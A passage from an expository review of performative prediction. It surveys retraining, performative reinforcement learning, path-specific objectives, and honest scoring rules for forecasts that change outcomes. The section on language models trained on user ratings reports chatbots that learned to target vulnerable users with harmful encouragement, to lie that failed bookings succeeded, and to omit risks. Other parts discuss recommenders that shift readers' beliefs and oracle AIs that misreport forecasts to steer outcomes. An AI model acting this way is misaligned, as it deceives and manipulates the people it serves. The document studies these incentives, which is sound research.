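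The researchers compared the methods on the credit-scoring simulator. With ε at 0.0001, the two-stage method settled after a few thousand samples, while the perturbation method was still improving after a million. Both predicted defaults more accurately than two versions of retraining by gradient steps. With ε at 100, far outside the range the theory covers, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, retraining improved little after about 10,000 samples, and the perturbation method never achieved useful accuracy.

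The result at ε = 100 is more informative than the one at ε = 0.0001. At 0.0001 the applicants hardly move, so stable and optimal policies should nearly coincide, and the gap between the methods may have more to do with how fast each one learns than with the objective it optimises. The simulator also suits the two-stage method, because the simulated applicants shift in exactly the linear way the method assumes.

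Real populations may also take time to respond. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) describes a political party that adjusts its platform after each poll, while voters' opinions gradually shift in response to the platform. The party wants the most support once opinions have settled, but each poll measures opinions that are still changing. If the party only refits its platform to the latest poll, it ignores its own influence on where opinions settle.

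Each step of the proposed algorithm sums two terms. One adapts the platform to the latest poll, and the other anticipates how far settled opinion would move if the platform changed. The party must estimate that sensitivity, but it doesn't need a full model of how opinions evolve. A proof by He and colleagues shows that the method approaches a point where the slope is zero about as fast as ordinary gradient descent does on a fixed population, although that point may not be the best platform overall.

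### Committing before others respond

The simulated loan applicants are an example of strategic classification, in which people know how a classifier works and change their features, at some cost, to get a better result. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice after considering how followers will respond to it in their own interest. Miller and colleagues point out that a performatively optimal classifier is the leader's best choice in this game.

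Suppose a college wants students with an ability of at least 60 out of 100, and equally many applicants have each whole-number ability. The college sees only a test score. The score equals ability unless the applicant pays for coaching, which can add up to 20 points, and applicants buy just enough to reach the cutoff if they can. With a cutoff of 60, everyone with an ability of 40 or more gets in. The college later finds that nearly all the students who scored exactly 60 have an ability below 60, so it raises the cutoff to 61. Applicants adjust their coaching, and the college raises the cutoff to 62.

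Retraining stops at 70. The applicants who score exactly 70 then have abilities from 50 to 70, and just over half of them are able enough, so rejecting them all would cause more errors than it prevented. A college that thinks as a leader sets the cutoff at 80 from the start. Everyone with an ability of 60 or more can reach 80 and nobody else can, so the college makes no mistakes. A cutoff of 80 is also stable, but retraining from 60 never reaches it.

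Under the leader's solution, every student with an ability between 60 and 79 now has to pay for coaching, a cost that the college's score leaves out. The solution also depends on the college really moving first. The leader's problem can also be hard to solve. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that finding even a local optimum in strategic classification is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as a broad class of local search problems with no known efficient general method.

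### One predictor for many losses

All these methods optimise for one loss, so an agent whose aims change has to start again. Kim and Perdomo found a way to avoid this for a restricted kind of performative effect. As Perdomo describes it, the outcome is yes or no and depends only on a person's features and on which of a few possible decisions the agent takes. The features don't change in response to the decision.

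The predictor gives each person a separate probability for each decision. For example, it might give a hospital patient a 20% chance of returning without follow-up care and an 8% chance with it. If a return costs 10,000 and follow-up costs 1,000, the expected cost is 2,000 without follow-up and 1,800 with it, so the hospital should offer it. If follow-up costs 1,500, the expected cost with it rises to 2,300, so the hospital shouldn't. The hospital used the same predictions both times and only changed the loss.

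Kim and Perdomo call this a performative omnipredictor and prove that an agent can find one efficiently. This is possible because, given the features and the decision, the outcome doesn't depend on the policy. A bank could use one to account for how interest rates affect defaults, but not for customers who open extra credit lines to improve their scores under its model.

### Agents that act over time

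In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions, and its policy π sets the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the agent receives a reward and moves to a new state. The usual theory assumes that the rewards and the transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to another) are fixed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets both depend on the deployed policy. For example, a recommender system changes how its users behave, and self-driving cars change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

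Let V(π, π′) be the expected total reward from following policy π′ in the environment that results from deploying π:

V(π, π′) = E[r₀ + c·r₁ + c²·r₂ + …].

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and c is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The performative value function V(π, π) is the total reward of a policy π in the environment it brings about. A performatively optimal policy has the highest V(π, π). A policy π is stable if no policy π′ makes V(π, π′) higher than V(π, π).

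Mandal and colleagues show the difference with two actions and a single state. If the agent takes action a with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b. Always taking b is stable and gives a reward of 1/2 per step. With ε = 0.2 and θ = 1/4, the rewards are 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, and the agent averages 0.525. Taking a some of the time increases the average because it raises the reward for b, but retraining would treat a as a mistake and remove it.

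Until recently, algorithms in this area relied on retraining, which turns each round into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Because retraining leaves out the agent's effect, it can only settle on a stable policy.

The convergence theorem of Mandal and colleagues requires strong conditions. A penalty must be added to the objective, with a weight that grows with the sensitivity of the environment. For five states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, the required weight is about 360,000, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10 if each reward is at most 1.

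Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, reach an optimal policy by applying the perturbation idea to V(π, π). Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Make many small random changes to the current policy, and try each change in both directions.
2. Measure the total reward of every altered policy in the environment that it produces itself.
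3. Use the differences to estimate how the performative value changes with the probability of each action in each state.
4. In each state, shift the policy a small step towards the action with the best estimate, while keeping every action's probability above a set minimum.

The guarantee requires that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, and that the agent visit every state reasonably often whatever its policy. The objective also includes a bonus for choosing actions at random, and the weight on this bonus must be large compared with the environment's response. Under these conditions, Chen and Huang prove that any policy at which the slope is zero is optimal for the score with the bonus included, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a false peak. Halving the remaining error takes about sixteen times as many policy evaluations.

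They tested the algorithm in a simulation with five states and four actions, in which the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy takes it. Always choosing the same action therefore gives a reward of 1 per step, and choosing evenly among the four gives 0.25. Retraining and the new algorithm both started from the even policy. Retraining never left it, because all actions give the same reward under that policy, while the new algorithm improved steadily.

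However, the simulation lies outside the theorem. The four actions are interchangeable, so the slope of the performative value is also zero at the even policy, but that policy isn't optimal. The algorithm probably escaped it because it moves a fixed fraction of the way towards whichever action looks best, even when the apparent advantage is only estimation error. The algorithm also used about 800,000 policy evaluations, which is feasible in a simulator but not for a platform that releases a few dozen models a year.

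In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) calculate the slope instead of estimating it from altered policies. They add two terms to the standard formula, one for the policy's effect on rewards and another for its effect on transitions, so the agent needs a model of how the environment responds. In a simulated grid world, their method reached an average total reward of about 18, while an established retraining method settled almost at once and stayed near 0. The proven guarantee is much weaker than this result, since it allows a shortfall of the same order as the largest total reward any policy could earn. Basu and colleagues note that this grid world is the only benchmark available for performative reinforcement learning.

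People often defend stability as a more modest goal than optimality because it needs weaker assumptions. In ordinary prediction, Farina and Perdomo's mixtures of models are stable however people respond. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this guarantee fails when the policy also changes the transitions. Without assumptions about the environment, a mixture of policies can still achieve local stability, in which alternatives are evaluated on the states that the deployed policies visit. But an alternative policy may visit quite different states, and Mandal constructs an environment in which every mixture falls short of full stability by at least a fixed amount. Optimality still needs stronger conditions than local stability does, but in reinforcement learning both optimality and full stability require assumptions about the environment.

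### Inaccurate on purpose

The main objection to optimising through one's effect is that the best policy may be deliberately inaccurate. The optimal forecaster of the coin says 83.3% when the truth is 76.7%. Miller and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which outcomes average 10 whatever the forecast, but their standard deviation equals the forecast. If loss is half the squared error, the stable forecast is 10, with an expected loss of 50. The optimal forecast is 5, with an expected loss of 25, because the reduction in variance more than offsets the average error of 5.

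Defenders reply that accuracy was only a means to a low loss. In an ordinary problem with a fixed population, an agent can lower its squared error only by fitting the population better, so nobody has to decide whether the fit or the low loss is the real aim. When forecasts change outcomes, an agent can also lower its loss by changing the population, and Perdomo concludes that people have to rethink what predictions are for and choose the loss accordingly. For example, Miller and colleagues suggest that a lender who also wants few defaults could add a penalty for populations with a high default rate.

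An agent responds to a penalty on the outcome itself only if it anticipates its effect on that outcome. Suppose inflation comes out at 2% plus half of what the central bank forecasts, so the only accurate forecast is 4%. The bank would prefer inflation of 3%, so it adds the squared distance between inflation and 3% to its squared forecasting error. If it repeatedly refits its forecast to the latest inflation data, it still ends up at 4%, because the added term is the same for every forecast once the data are fixed. If it instead optimises through its effect on inflation, it forecasts 3% and inflation comes out at 3.5%, which halves its total loss.

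But this bank is now wrong by half a point every year, and the calculation assumes that the public keeps believing it, because the distribution map leaves out any loss of trust. A bank that included trust in its model might well choose a more honest forecast, but only because honesty would improve its score.

The reply is convincing when the loss measures something the agent has at stake, such as money lost on bad loans. It is weaker when other people rely on the forecast, because they wanted to know what would happen, and the forecaster's low loss doesn't help them. Omnipredictors avoid the conflict in some cases. For example, a hospital can keep an accurate probability for each treatment and influence outcomes only through its choice of treatment, so it never has to misstate a risk. The central bank doesn't have this option, because its forecast is itself the action that changes inflation.

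## Removing the reward for changing the population

A central bank that steers inflation through its forecasts knows which rate it wants, but the designers of a news feed usually can't say what interests or political beliefs their readers should have. A feed scored on clicks can raise its score either by learning what readers like or by changing their tastes to ones that are easier to serve. An agent that optimises through its own effect will use whichever works better, and making people predictable may be easier than understanding them. To prevent this with a better score, the designers would have to decide which changes in people count as improvements.

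Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid that decision by taking away the agent's reason to change people. The agent may know that its choices affect readers, but it gets no credit for clicks won that way or for keeping readers as they are. If a good article changes someone's mind, the agent loses nothing, so it has no reason to hide the article.

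### Learners with no reward for looking ahead

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. They don't think such shifts are always bad. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to falsify its own predictions by making drivers brake. They worried about learners that exploit a shift when the designers only wanted a good fit to the data. Ordinary training often keeps learners from discovering this opportunity, and the researchers asked whether a small change in the training method could reveal it.

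In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The training method counts only the current round's reward, so the agent should defect, and it passes the test if it does. An agent that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its later situation. In a news feed, the same tendency would mean influencing readers now to get more clicks later.

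A plain learner, which adjusts its policy after each reward, almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated, although the reward had not changed. This happened even when replacement followed every round. The researchers argue that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it is collecting the benefit when the method picks which learners to copy.

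The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Even with no weight on future rewards, it cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. If its previous moves had been random, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that tends to repeat itself has usually just made the same move, which pulls the average for defecting towards −0.5 and the average for cooperating towards 0. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that giving future rewards no weight doesn't guarantee that a learner will act as if only the immediate reward mattered.

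As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among several copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each cooperative move went to a different learner. Cooperation fell nearly to the plain learner's level, although it still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners.

They also simulated a news service. Readers became more interested in any topic the service showed them, and those who liked their recommendations visited more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Once accuracy passed about 60%, those interests changed more than under ordinary training at the same accuracy, so better prediction alone doesn't explain the difference. Rotating the learners did not work in this simulation.

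These learners were very small. In the prisoner's dilemma, the whole policy was a single number, and the simulation's designers had programmed the readers' drift. Still, the experiments showed that the training method, as well as the score, affects whether a learner exploits its influence. Later experiments have looked for similar behaviour in language models.

### When the reward itself can change

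A recommender that changes its readers also changes how they judge its recommendations. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build this into the usual model of an agent acting over time. Along with the state of the world, s, they track the person's state of mind, m, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The agent's action a affects both, and each state of mind has its own reward function, R_m. A recommender that maximises clicks over time is roughly maximising

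R_{m₀}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_{m₁}(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …,

so the person judges each step in the state of mind they have at that step.

In one example, Bob's feed can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want the theories, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. With a horizon of three steps or more, the highest-scoring policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

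A shorter horizon would protect Bob, because the agent would stop counting rewards before it benefited from the conversion. It also rules out influence that takes many steps. But some influence earns reward immediately and does harm later. Clickbait gets a click today but erodes the reader's trust in the site, so an agent that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while a more far-sighted agent would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

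They then compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement the agent should serve.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step as the person judges it at the time | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | Every step as the person judges it at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | Every step as the person judged things at the start | Locks in the person's starting views |
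| Natural shifts reward | Every step as the person would have judged it if the agent had done nothing | Can't help people improve beyond their natural course, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's mind to develop as it would have anyway | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step only | Allows clickbait and makes the agent less capable |
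| Privileged reward | Every step as one "correct" version of the person would judge it | Somebody has to pick the correct version |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every version of the person likes at least as much as inaction, and that can't be improved for one version without hurting another | Often allows only inaction |

Serving a person's initial wishes can also go wrong. In another of the paper's examples, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. An agent scored on Derek's initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

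ParetoUD is the only one of the eight that guarantees no version of the person would have preferred the agent to do nothing. For Bob, it permits nothing, since his original self objects to every conspiracy theory. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes this as evidence that caution alone makes the problem trivial, and that designers also need a view on which changes in preferences are good. Carroll and colleagues make the related point that we can't tell from the numbers alone whether converting Bob is wrong. If the feed offered piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved, many people would approve of the same policy.

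### Scoring only the permitted routes

Path-specific objectives give designers a way to block some kinds of influence without blocking all of them. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world delicate if designers can't easily say what they want for it and an agent that tried to change it could easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. The designers draw a graph of the routes by which an action can affect the reward, and the agent gets credit only for effects that avoid the delicate part. The calculation has three steps:

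1. Choose a default behaviour and predict how the delicate part would develop under it.
2. For each action the agent could take, calculate the reward as if the delicate part had developed in that default way, while everything else responds to the action.
3. Take the action with the highest result.

If the whole population is delicate, this amounts to minimising DPR(θ₀, θ′), where a fixed baseline policy θ₀ shapes the data and θ′ is scored on that data.

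In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates every reward as if the person were still on the path, so it expects nothing from the short way and takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent updates their position and takes the short way. It therefore has no incentive to change the delicate part, here the person's position, though it still responds when something else changes it.

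Farquhar and colleagues also reran the news simulation, treating readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since a service may reasonably win loyalty by being good. Interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Rotating the learners, by contrast, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

Some drift remained in every version, and even random recommendations caused a little. Simulated readers grow fonder of whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if unintended influence is fairly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and admit is hard to prove. If the articles that most interest a reader are also the ones that would radicalise them, an agent will radicalise that reader even with no incentive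 to do so.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, deal with side effects more directly. They use records from past recommenders to model how users' preferences change, predict what a new recommender would do to the same users, and penalise unwanted shifts before anyone deploys it. This can catch accidental harm, but designers must again decide which shifts are unwanted.

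### Language models trained on users' approval

User ratings cost a chatbot company nothing, which makes them attractive as training data. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what might happen if a company optimised for them. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, they collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and trained the chatbot towards the good ones and away from the bad ones.

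Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, the chatbot encouraged drug use when the user wanted encouragement. When a travel booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded. When users asked whether to try something dangerous, it left out the risks.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning that these users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from details in their background and gave them harmful encouragement while treating everyone else properly. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

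Countermeasures helped only partly. The harmful behaviour in the therapy chats persisted even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data, although the chatbot's test scores improved. Filtering out harmful conversations from the training data with another model worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

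The conversations lasted only one or two turns, which supports the point that short horizons don't prevent harmful influence. But the experiment is better evidence that training leads a chatbot to exploit ratings than that it leads a chatbot to change people. In most of the settings, the chatbot was pleasing users as they already were. It changed what users went on to do only in the advice setting, where the researchers had made harmful choices lead to good experiences and higher ratings, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

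A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it after three days. Willison (2025) highlighted OpenAI's admission that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI thought this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

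Sycophancy in released models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because much of it comes from training before the preference stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The evidence on still earlier stages is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in models trained only to predict text did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

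*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examines human preferences in three datasets. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, without further training.

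Neither study involved a model learning repeatedly from its own users, so they don't contradict Williams and colleagues. But they do show that flattery alone doesn't prove a model has learned to influence its score. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), training on a learned reward makes flattery worse, roughly, if answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher reward on average than answers that don't. The small gaps in Meta's data suggest a small increase. The paper also calculates the smallest penalty on agreement that stops the increase, which removes the reward for flattery while changing the training as little as possible.

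### The dispute over steering people

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about human forecasters. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists published alarming forecasts, people became more careful, and infections often fell short of the forecasts. *Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) recounts an argument by Philippe van Basshuysen and colleagues that a model behind such forecasts could deserve credit for its good effects even though its predictions had failed. They allowed this credit only in hindsight and opposed choosing a model for its likely influence.

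Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied that influencing people is never a legitimate purpose for a model. Lockdowns do harm as well as good, and reasonable people weigh the two differently. Modellers who publish an unlikely worst case to get people to stay at home make that judgement for the public while appearing only to report the science. Ortmann calls this performative paternalism. The modellers hide what they are doing, take over a decision that belongs to politicians and the public, misdescribe the epidemic, and may bring about an outcome that many people oppose.

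Ortmann accepts much of this but denies that forecasters can avoid the problem by staying neutral. Suppose an economist knows that forecasting a bank run would make one more likely. Publishing the forecast, keeping quiet and building the depositors' reaction into the forecast may each lead to a different outcome, so the economist can't avoid influencing which one happens. Ignoring the effect would mislead people about something the economist can foresee. Even a conditional statement can change the outcome. If economists keep repeating that the bank will fail once 10% of customers withdraw their money, they may cause so much alarm that 5% is enough.

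Ortmann thinks steering is acceptable when it is open and authorised, as when a government asks economists to design an auction. Hidden steering may also be justifiable in narrow circumstances. Some game-theory models of climate change imply that each country gains by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do. If governments believe such a model and give up on cutting emissions, their belief helps make its prediction come true. Scientists who keep presenting the model as a plain description are already influencing the outcome.

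This argument shows that removing an agent's reward for influence does not make it neutral, because its designers still choose the baseline and which routes of influence to block. It is a much weaker justification for a feed that changes its readers to get more clicks, because Ortmann's exceptions depend on a public mandate or on a harm that makes some choice unavoidable, and a click count provides neither.

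### The cost of giving no credit for influence

Some agents exist to change people. If a tutoring program's score assumed that pupils knew only what they would have known without it, the program would get no credit for successful teaching. Its designers would have to count its effects through pupils' knowledge while still excluding its effects through, for example, their political beliefs. That is easier than specifying the ideal pupil, but it still requires judging which changes are good.

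A shop has the same problem when it sets prices. Its objective must still count the effect of prices on demand, or the shop will always want to charge more.

The baseline is also hard to know. A new feed can record its readers' interests on the first day, but nobody knows what people who have used a feed for ten years would believe if it had never existed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't measure a path-specific effect beyond a single step without further assumptions. The calculation combines a person's beliefs under the default behaviour with the rest of the world's response to a different action, and the two never occur together.

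A poor baseline can also make the agent perform worse. If the forecaster is scored on how the biased coin would land after an announcement of 50%, it scores best by announcing 70%, the same error that occurs in the first round of retraining. The forecast is wrong even though the forecaster has nothing to gain from steering the coin.

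## Honest forecasts when the forecast changes the outcome

People who read a forecast usually want it to still be right after they have read it. Proper scoring rules are the standard tool for getting honest forecasts, but their guarantee of honesty assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyzed what happens when a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. They had in mind an oracle, a proposed kind of safe AI that makes forecasts but pursues no goals of its own. But if an oracle's forecasts can move stock prices, and it scores higher when prices are easier to predict, it has a reason to influence the world. The same mathematics applies to a human forecaster.

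### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. One common rule is the quadratic score:

S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²).

From here on, p is the list of announced probabilities, one for each possible outcome, and i is the outcome that occurs. (In the coin example, p was the true chance.) Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Announcing 70% earns 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.58. The expected score falls to 0.56 for announcing 80% and to 0.40 for announcing 100%. The rule is strictly proper, meaning that if forecasts don't affect outcomes, every dishonest forecast has a lower expected score than the honest one. With two outcomes, the quadratic score is 1 minus twice the squared error, so it ranks forecasts in the same order as squared error does.

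However, honest forecasts don't all have the same expected score. With two outcomes, let p be the announced chance of the first, and let G(p) be the forecaster's expected score when p is also the true chance. For the quadratic score, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 for an honest forecast of 50% and 1 for an honest forecast of 100%. This difference does no harm in weather forecasting, because announcing a forecast can't make the weather more predictable.

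### Why the honest forecast is rarely the best one

Let f(p) be the probabilities of the outcomes once the forecast p is public. A forecaster who knows f and wants the highest expected score chooses p to maximise S(p, f(p)), where p appears twice, just as θ does in the performative risk. A forecast is honest if f(p) = p, that is, if p is a fixed point of f.

Oesterheld and colleagues start from a result by Gneiting and Raftery, who showed that every proper scoring rule can take the form

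S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)ᵀ(q − p),

where q is the true distribution, G curves upward and g is the slope of G. With two outcomes, this is easy to draw. Announcing p selects the straight line that touches the curve G at p, and the expected score is the height of that line at the true probability q. Because the curve bends upward, each line runs below it everywhere except at the point of contact. The forecaster therefore does best by announcing q.

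When the forecast changes the outcome, f(p) takes the place of q. For two outcomes, the slope of S(p, f(p)) as p rises is then

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

These are the general forms of the two terms in the coin's gradient. The accuracy term, g′(p)(f(p) − p), is zero at an honest forecast, but the effect term, g(p)f′(p), usually isn't. With more outcomes, the effect term becomes g(p)ᵀDf(p), where Df(p) is the matrix of rates at which each outcome's probability changes with each part of the forecast.

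A forecaster can therefore improve its expected score by misreporting slightly. The penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the misreport, while the gain from shifting the outcome grows in proportion to it, so the gain is larger when the misreport is small enough. Honesty can be optimal only if that gain happens to vanish at the honest forecast, for example because the outcome stops responding there, or because the honest forecast is exactly 50%, where the quadratic score has no slope. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is a smooth function drawn at random from any reasonably spread-out distribution, the probability of such a coincidence is zero. Forecasts of 0% or 100% are an exception, since the forecaster can't exaggerate them any further.

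Switching to another strictly proper rule doesn't solve the problem in general. For every such rule and every forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a population in which that forecast is the only honest one but a dishonest forecast scores higher. Under the two forms of influence that Chan (2022) examined in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, no fine for forecasters caught misreporting makes the honest forecast optimal either, except possibly when that forecast is 0%, 50% or 100%.

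### A forecast bank run

In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI announces the chance p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true chance then becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so those are the honest forecasts.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance afterwards | Expected quadratic score |
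|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same score, although the bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after the second. The highest-scoring forecast is a 100% chance of a run, which makes a run nearly certain but still overstates its probability by 5.4 percentage points.

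The slope formula shows why 90% isn't the best forecast. At 90%, g is 4 × 0.9 − 2 = 1.6 and f′ is 0.64, so the score rises by about 0.01 for each percentage point the forecaster adds. At 10% the slope is negative, so a forecaster who started there and made only small improvements would move down to about 3%, where the true chance would be about 8%, and would never find the higher score at 100%.

### How large the error can get

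At the best forecast the two terms of the slope cancel, unless that forecast lies at the edge of the range. This limits the error:

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖Df(p)‖ · ‖g(p)‖ / γ.

The error can be large if the outcome responds strongly to the forecast (‖Df(p)‖) or if the forecaster gains a lot from shifting the outcome (‖g(p)‖). It must be small if the score drops steeply for inaccurate forecasts, as measured by γ, the curvature of G at p. For two outcomes and the quadratic score, the bound is the slope of f times the distance of the forecast from 50%. If each percentage point of forecast moves the outcome by a fifth of a point, the forecast can be wrong by up to 10 points. For the biased coin, the best forecast is 33.3 points above 50% and is wrong by a fifth of that, about 6.7 points, which equals the bound.

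With two outcomes, a designer can choose a scoring rule for which g is small compared with the curvature everywhere. For example, if g(p) = e^(Kp), the curvature is K times g, and the error is at most the steepest slope of f divided by K. If that slope is 0.5 and the designer wants to guarantee errors of at most one percentage point, K must be at least 50.

Unfortunately, this makes the penalties for misreporting very uneven. With K = 50, the same small misreport is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily when the true chance is 67% as when it is 50%. An AI trained on such a score might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%, and nobody would pay a human expert millions for accuracy in one case and pennies in the other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy guarantee has the same defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.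 The rule also ranks the fixed points. In the bank example, it would push the forecaster to about 90%, and its mirror image would push the forecaster to about 10%.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A two-outcome forecast can move only up or down, so the rule has to penalize dishonest forecasts heavily along just one dimension. A three-outcome forecast can also shift probability among outcomes while the score for honest reporting stays about the same, and no rule can be steeply curved in all these directions everywhere. When the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest error any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

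To see how large errors typically are, the researchers generated 1,000 random linear responses with five outcomes and found the forecast with the highest quadratic score in 948 of them. The average distance between forecast and truth was 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and in a quarter of cases it was above 0.138. Errors of more than 5 to 10% were also common with two outcomes. But a single forecast had a lot of influence in these simulations. On average, the outcome could move more than half as far as the forecast did, which is probably unusual outside finance and politics.

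### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

A simple repair is to keep the accuracy term in the slope formula and drop the other one. Programmers do this with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat part of a formula as a constant while the software calculates how to adjust the model. If f(p) is the constant, training always moves the forecast towards f(p), so the forecast can settle only where it equals f(p).

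Ordinary training usually leaves out the effect term. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, think leaving it out is safer than maximising S(p, f(p)). Readers get accurate information, and the forecaster doesn't choose among fixed points to raise its own score.

But nobody else chooses among the fixed points either. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 59% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 61% drifts up to 90%, so whether the bank survives depends on where training happened to begin. Treutlein and Hudson recommend such a forecaster mainly when the only fixed point is acceptable or when most of the fixed points are probably harmless.

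A fixed point may also not exist. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast up to 70% is too low, and any forecast above 70% is too high, so training moves the forecast back and forth across the threshold. Worse still, a forecaster that maximised its score would announce exactly 70%, so the unit would withhold the extra care and 90% of these patients would die.

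A stop-gradient can also fail to prevent steering. If developers try many training settings and keep those with the best final scores, they select for the full S(p, f(p)), much as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. A policy-gradient method, which tries forecasts and reinforces those that score well, also restores the term that the stop-gradient removes. And a model trained only on historical data, which its forecasts could not influence, might learn to search for forecasts that score well, then begin to steer outcomes once people read its forecasts.

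Prediction markets weaken the incentive but don't remove it. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a market whose public forecast is a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. A trader with 1% of the weight has 1% of the influence, so the bound on that trader's error is a hundred times smaller. If every trader has little weight, the market's forecast is close to a fixed point, but a few traders with large weights are enough to move it away from one.

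### Forecasts that nobody reads

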